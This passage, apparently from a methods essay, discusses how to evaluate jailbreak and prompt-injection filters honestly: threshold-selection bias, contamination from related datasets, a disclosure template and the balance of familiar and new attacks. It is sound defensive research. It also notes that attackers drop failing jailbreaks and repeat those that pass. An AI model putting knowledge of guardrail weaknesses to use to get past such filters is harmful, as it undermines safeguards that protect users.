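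Suppose a developer tries every combination of five neighbour counts and four thresholds on 200 test items, and that all 20 settings have a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200}$, or 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, or 5.3 points. But the settings share the same test items and make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the bias is $5.3\sqrt{1-0.8}$, or about 2.4 points, which is still enough to change the ranking of two similar filters.

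*GuardNet* calls the 200 JailbreakBench prompts a blind benchmark, but it ranks classifiers by the highest F1 that any threshold achieves on those same prompts. Half of the prompts are harmful, so even a useless classifier scores at least 0.67, because a threshold that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is a fairer basis for the ranking because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

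The same paper reports that a Protect AI detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench. The 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold. The paper treats the contrast as evidence of memorisation, but the detector may have failed on JailbreakBench because it was built mainly to find prompt injections, and JailbreakBench consists largely of direct requests.

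Developers can avoid selection leakage by tuning on other datasets. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, has a separate validation split of more than 20,000 examples, which its developers used only to choose the configuration and thresholds. Setting aside part of the target dataset for tuning is less satisfactory, even if those items are left out of the test. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) calls this unrealistic for systems meant to learn from a few examples, because their users rarely have extra labelled data for validation.

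A threshold chosen on test labels can still be useful if the developer presents its performance as an upper bound. Shire and Kim calculate such a threshold, which they call an oracle, to find out whether any setting could meet their target for false positives. They treat the result as a limit on what a deployed detector could achieve.

A developer can also tune a filter by editing its retrieval store. If they read the filter's mistakes on a test set and add similar prompts to the store, they have used the test set for tuning, even if no added prompt matches a test item. The test set is then a validation set, and a fair final score requires new items.

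### Claims in order of strength

A developer can make several claims about a dataset without a training split, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset has no training split | The dataset's documentation | Copies, sibling datasets and pretraining on the same pages |
| No related dataset was used | A full list of training and store datasets, each traced to its source | Copies in web text or other unlisted data |
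| A search found a stated number of matches | The data searched, the matching rule and the share of planted copies it found | Matches the search can't detect, and similar data that are not copies |
| The test data are a stated distance from the training data | Similarity to the nearest training items, compared with a reference | The distance may not matter for the task |
| Performance held without related data | Scores with and without them, and after removing the same amount at random | Related data in parts that the developer didn't rebuild |

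*Erase the Injected Region* (2026), a paper on defending against prompt injections in images, audio and video, makes only the weakest claim, that a test set of 75 attack instructions has no additional training or validation split. It makes no claim about distribution on that basis. It also explains that this set shares all its harmless items with another test set. A system that gave few false alarms on one would therefore give few on the other, so the two false-alarm results are not independent evidence.

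A developer who claims that no related dataset was used has to trace each dataset to its source. A list of dataset names would not show that Aegis and the training data for Granite Guardian both draw on HH-RLHF. MTEB's zero-shot score has the same limitation, because it counts only the benchmark's own datasets and not others drawn from the same sources.

Dates can add support when a search finds no matches, especially when part of the training data is closed. *SoundnessBench* (2026) uses public conference submissions to test whether models can recognise sound research proposals. Its developers ran an extra test using only submissions to the 2026 conference and models with documented training cutoffs before September 2025, where such documentation existed. They call this a "reduced-contamination-risk analysis" and don't claim that the benchmark is free of contamination.

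A cosine similarity of 0.6 means little without a reference value. One option is to compare the new dataset with an ordinary test split from the training sources. If items in that split have an average similarity of 0.8 to their nearest training item, and items in the new dataset average 0.6, the new dataset is farther from the training data as measured by that encoder. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes methods that measure the difference between training and test data using the evaluated model's own representation. Repeating the comparison with an independent encoder is a useful second check.

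An average similarity can also hide copies. If 190 of 200 test items have a similarity of 0.5 to their nearest training item and the other ten are exact copies, the average is only 0.525. The developer should therefore report the whole distribution of similarities and the result of a search for matches.

The strongest claim requires removing related data and measuring the score again. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* did this with the training images closest to each test set. The result still applies only to the data removed, and other related data can help, as HarmBench helped with AdvBench.

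### What to report

Many developers won't be able to answer every question about their system. Zhang and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 language models and found that developers had reported train-test overlap or released training data that others could search for only nine of them. A report therefore needs to allow "unknown" as an answer, as the disclosure form by Angulo and colleagues does.

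Their experience also suggests asking for facts rather than judgements. Two people from outside the team applied the scheme to published documents, and their median agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about when a question applied. Asking "Which datasets are in the store?" instead of "Is the test contaminated?" would mostly avoid this kind of disagreement.

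The template below has example answers for an invented jailbreak filter, tested on an invented dataset of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with no training split.

| Part | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Base model, training data, which data were searched and how | Pretraining data unknown. All fine-tuning pairs searched by text and meaning: no matches for the 200 test prompts. The search found 46 of 50 planted rewordings. |
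| Store | Version, sources, number of test items with a match, scores before and after cleaning | 14,000 prompts. Six harmful test prompts had a match. Recall was 81% before cleaning and 78% after. |
| Classifier | Base model and training data, searched in the same way | None: the filter uses only a similarity threshold. |
| Related datasets | Shared authors or sources, and the score without them | The store includes 500 prompts by the authors of the test set. Recall was 64% without them. |
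| Tuning | Every setting chosen, the data used to choose it, and the number of test runs | Threshold chosen on another dataset's validation split and then fixed. Three test runs, all reported. |

The report should state the search rule because "decontaminated" can mean very little, as Oblakov and colleagues found with Aegis-2.0. If the system can search the web, the report also needs to include a check of each run's search logs.

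Without this information, the developer might write:

> The test set has no training split, so the filter's recall of 81% demonstrates out-of-distribution generalisation.

The evidence supports a different statement:

> The filter blocked 78 of 100 harmful prompts after we removed matching entries from its store, and 64 after we also removed a dataset by the same authors. We chose the threshold on other data. We do not know whether the encoder's pretraining data included the test prompts.

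The figure of 64 is the best available estimate of how well the filter blocks harmful prompts from an unfamiliar source. The figure of 78 is still useful to someone who expects prompts like those already in the store. A complete report would also give each version's false-positive rate on the 100 harmless prompts, because a filter can block more attacks just by blocking more prompts of every kind.

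### Coverage or novelty

One objection is that a test should cover the tasks a system will face, and that this matters more than whether the test is new to the system. A company that installs a jailbreak filter wants it to stop the attacks its users will send. If most of those attacks are well known, training on them is sensible, and a test that leaves them out will underestimate the filter's value.

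The comparison by Zizzo and colleagues gives this view some support. They argue that if public datasets adequately represent the range of jailbreaks, simple classifiers can compete with large language models while using a fraction of the compute. If the datasets don't, researchers lack the data to show that the larger models generalise better. The team also suggests that a simple classifier could be a viable defence if its developers keep retraining it on new datasets.

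Coverage is a reasonable goal, but a test of coverage still has to exclude copied items. A filter that stores every known attack will block exact copies of them, but that doesn't show whether it will block the next variant. Public benchmarks may also cover less than they appear to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts, with contamination as a possible cause. The new prompts could also be harder, in which case the public benchmarks didn't cover attacks of that difficulty.

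The mix of familiar and unfamiliar attacks can change too. If a share $w$ of attacks resembles the training data, the filter's overall recall is

$$R = w\,R_{\text{familiar}} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{new}}$$

If we take BERT's recall on the two sets, 91.7% and 74.7%, as rough estimates, overall recall is 90.0% when nine attacks in ten are familiar and 83.2% when half are. A company that sorts customer emails can estimate $w$ from past messages and expect it to change slowly. With a jailbreak filter, attackers influence $w$ because they can drop the attacks that fail and repeat the ones that get through. A company running such a filter therefore needs both recall figures, and the one for new attacks becomes more important as attackers learn what the filter blocks.
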